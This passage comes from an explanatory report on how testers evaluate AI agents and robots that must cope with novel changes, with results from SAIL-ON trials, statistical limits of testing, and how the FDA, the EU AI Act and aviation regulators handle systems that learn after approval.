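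The testers also scored the first and last tenth of the tasks after a change, which roughly correspond to the depth of the drop and the final level of performance. These scores are noisy because they cover so few tasks. If the change came after 40 of 100 games, the first tenth of the remaining 60 would be six games, and a win rate of 60% over six games has a standard error of 20 percentage points. Repeating the trial 30 times would reduce the error to about 4 points.

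The Monopoly results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) show why testers need to score detection and performance separately. The paper's agent played against three simple opponents, so an equally good player would win about 25% of games. An independent team ran the evaluation. The changes to the game introduced new classes of things, altered the attributes of existing ones or changed how it represented them. The table gives four of the ten rows of results.

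| Change | Detected by the agent | Detected by the best rival | Games won by the agent | Games won by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

With hard changes of class, the agent detected twice as many changes as its best rival but won far fewer games. It missed about two thirds of the hard changes of representation but still won more often than in the original game. Perhaps those changes hardly affected its strategy. Its win rate also rose after medium changes of attribute, so a change can make a task easier.

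Holder and colleagues also conclude from the whole programme that performance after a change doesn't depend directly on detecting it. Being able to describe a change didn't significantly help agents adapt to it either. Some agents that never adapted coped well because their approach didn't depend on the details that had changed, which supports using invariant systems where they are sufficient.

The Monopoly trials kept each change in place through the last game, so they didn't test whether an agent could still play by the original rules, and an agent that had completely forgotten those rules would have lost no points.

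SAIL-ON also had a military scenario, described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), in which an agent scored 1 for completing the mission, 0.5 for detecting the change and aborting, and 0 for failing. Partial credit for aborting makes sense when failure could kill people, although the right amount depends on how bad failure is. But an agent that completes the mission is also supposed to detect and describe the change, so it is unclear how to score an invariant agent that succeeds without noticing it.

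*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes GNOME, a test that SAIL-ON used with a library of about 45–50 undisclosed changes. Once a change appears, it stays for the rest of the tournament. The rules forbid agents from detecting a change through syntactic cues, such as an unfamiliar name in the data. GNOME scores agents by the percentage change in their win ratio, which again can't distinguish a harder game from a weaker player. Asawa and colleagues' 2026 benchmark avoids part of this problem by running the same agent with and without its history.

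### Testing for changes that nobody listed

Testers can't write a test for a change they haven't thought of, but they can include changes that the system's designers didn't think of. It helps to have another team write a library of changes and keep it secret, as in SAIL-ON. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy also makes results difficult for outside reviewers to verify. The library also becomes less secret over time, because designers learn about the changes from the results and start preparing for them.

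A checklist can help testers find kinds of change they have neglected. Rostamnia and colleagues sort robots' reasons for adapting into six categories, shown here with possible examples for the delivery robot: knowledge (an outdated map), perception (a dirty camera), actuation (a weak motor), system (a failed computer), mission (a new destination) and environment (a crowded corridor). A team that had tested only lighting and floor surfaces would see that it had covered just one or two of the six. Testers could also withhold an entire category from the designers during development, which is a harder test than withholding a few examples from every category.

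Passing all the secret tests still leaves considerable uncertainty. If an agent passes 50 randomly chosen changes without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. It takes about 300 passes to bring this down to 1%. Both figures apply only to changes drawn from the same source as the tests, so 300 variations in lighting tell us nothing about a failed motor.

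Testers also can't easily tell in advance which changes will be hard. Holder and colleagues report that no clear set of variables determines a task's difficulty, which also depends on the agent. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) tries to estimate the complexity of the domain itself, because earlier frameworks described novelty through an agent's performance. Until such estimates are reliable, testers can't conclude from scores of 80% in Monopoly and 60% in Angry Birds that an agent adapts better to Monopoly.

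### How much evidence each approach needs

An invariant system requires evidence of how one rule performs across its uncertainty set. This can take a lot of testing, but the results remain valid as long as the rule and the set stay the same.

Testers of a responsive system need evidence about every stored response, the selector, and what happens when the selector chooses wrongly or the system switches responses. With four controllers for four conditions, there are 16 combinations of controller and condition, and 12 possible switches from one controller to another. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot, with about 13,000 gaits, has roughly 169 million possible switches. Nobody can test them all, so the case for such a system has to rest on samples, a mathematical argument or a dependable fallback.

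An adaptive system is even harder to test, because the rule it will eventually follow doesn't exist yet. Testers have to test the learning process on many histories, including misleading ones like the steady crosswind. The order of events also matters, and ten conditions can occur in more than 3.6 million orders.

Designers can reduce this burden by using projection to limit what the system may learn. In the running example, suppose a lies between 1 and 1.8, and projection keeps k between 1.2 and 1.6. Whatever the system learns, the mismatch can't exceed 0.6 and the lasting error can't exceed 2.5, so testers need to check only the two ranges. However, a fixed k of 1.4 would guarantee a lasting error of at most 1.67, so the learner has a weaker guarantee even if it usually performs better. A run-time monitor can provide a similar guarantee by blocking dangerous commands.

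Developers can also collect data and retrain the system, but install the new version only after it passes its tests. Each version needs the same evidence as a system that doesn't learn. A full official approval for every version would be slow, so some regulators approve a plan for future changes in advance.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis on 29 December 2022. A manufacturer doesn't need a new approval for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explained how to write such plans for devices that use AI, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows what the agency expects.

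A plan has three parts. For a hypothetical program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, the description of modifications might permit retraining on images from new scanners. The modification protocol would set out how the manufacturer collects data, retrains the program and tests it, including a pass mark such as detecting at least 92% of cases. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks, including the risk that the program gets worse on images from old scanners.

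The guidance covers both updates that people install and those that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". It therefore allows adaptive devices in principle, if the manufacturer can specify the permitted changes and their tests beforehand. The test data must not be used in training and should generally come from different sites, to guard against a program that has learned patterns specific to one hospital.

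These conditions keep the range of learning fairly narrow. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of modifications. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a change outside the plan, or one that departs from its protocol, can require a new submission. The law also prevents approved changes from setting a new standard for other devices. A manufacturer seeking clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version of the existing device from before any changes under the plan.

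Other regulators may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for them. How to regulate devices that use generative AI is less settled, and on 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

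### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, also lets developers specify changes in advance. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must do a new assessment for any later change that it didn't plan for in the original one and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

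Article 15 also requires providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A fleet that repeatedly retrains on its own driving would have this kind of feedback loop.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for those in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

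Aircraft and cars come under separate rules. The Act requires the authorities that write those rules to take account of its technical requirements, which include Article 15 but not Article 43. An aircraft manufacturer therefore can't assume that Article 43's exemption for predetermined changes applies.

### Aviation

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, outlined how it is turning those requirements into aviation rules (EASA, 2026). It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, including systems trained by supervised and unsupervised machine learning. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had yet to respond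 to them. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. NPA 2025-07 is still a draft, so manufacturers can't yet use it to get a system approved.

EASA has also published technical guidance in stages. Its March 2024 concept paper covered models that developers train and freeze before approval, and left out learning in service. A proposed new issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and advanced automation with no person present. This addition doesn't by itself permit aircraft to learn in flight, because developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system in simulation and then freeze it, as they did with the robot dog in RMA.

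The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation and so needs continuing assurance. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and doesn't authorise either kind.
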